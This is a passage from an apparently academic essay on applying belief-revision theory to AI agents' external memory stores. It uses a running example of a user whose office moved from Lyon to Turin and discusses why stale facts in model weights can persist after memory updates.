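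*STALE* (2026) provides some evidence that such measures help. Its prototype, CUPMEM, marks entries as active or stale when new information arrives and looks for other entries that the change might affect. If an old value is no longer safe to use and nothing has replaced it, CUPMEM marks the current value as unknown. It could do this with Ana's country of residence after the news about Turin, much as the believer with base A can end up with no view on it. If a question contains an outdated assumption, such as "Which French town does Ana commute from?", CUPMEM blocks the assumption before the model answers. With GPT-4o-mini, these steps raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong.

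### When the weights hold the old fact

Joanna is an invented person, so GPT-4o had no earlier belief about her diet. Ana's case is harder, because the model learned in training that she works in Lyon. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that AGM is difficult to apply when an agent's beliefs may be spread across its memory, its prompt and its weights.

Let B_n(M, S) be the set of sentences that model M affirms within n steps of reasoning when it can search store S. Successfully revising S by a sentence t guarantees that t is in S, but a user needs t to be in B_n(M, S).

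If the search finds "Turin", the model often uses it. *The Memory Trust Gap* cites earlier work showing that text in a prompt can override what a model learned in training. But Slocum and colleagues found that the override may last only until someone challenges the fact.

If the search finds nothing, the model answers from its weights. The question "Who works in the Lyon office?" doesn't mention Ana, so a search may miss the entry about her new job, and the model may still name her. SERAC has the same weakness.

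Contraction is even less reliable than revision. Suppose someone removes "Ana works in Lyon" from the store without adding anything, because they no longer know where she works. The store may no longer imply l, but the model can still supply it:

l ∉ Cn(S) does not guarantee l ∉ B_n(M, S).

Kumiho treats a missing triple as something the agent doesn't believe, but the model can still draw on its weights. Park attributes its success at declining trick questions to the store containing nothing made up, which leaves the model with "nothing to hallucinate from". Yet in Park's tests the model made up 21 answers despite having the right memory. To stop a model from affirming something it learned in training, the store has to add an entry, such as CUPMEM's mark for an unknown value, whereas for Hansson giving up a belief can only make the base smaller.

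BeliefBank and REFLEX avoid the problem by giving the user the solver's answer, but this works only for questions about statements in their graphs. An agent could apply the same idea to its actions. *Always-On Agents* describes a proposal to turn users' corrections into rules that an agent must satisfy before it completes an action. Such a rule could block a hotel booking in Lyon if the store records that Ana's office is in Turin, whatever the model's weights contain. The rules would protect only the kinds of action their designers anticipated.

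Asking a model what it believes does not reliably predict what it will do. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which commands switched a value back and forth, so the value written down earlier was sometimes outdated. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about the current value scored 0.99 when the written value was still correct, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the written value was outdated, they scored 0.28, because the model tended to report the old value. Reasoning raised the second score to 0.77. But a correct value in the prompt or in the model's answer still did not ensure a safe action. Checking whether an assistant will book Ana's hotel in the right city therefore requires testing the bookings it makes as well as inspecting its memory.
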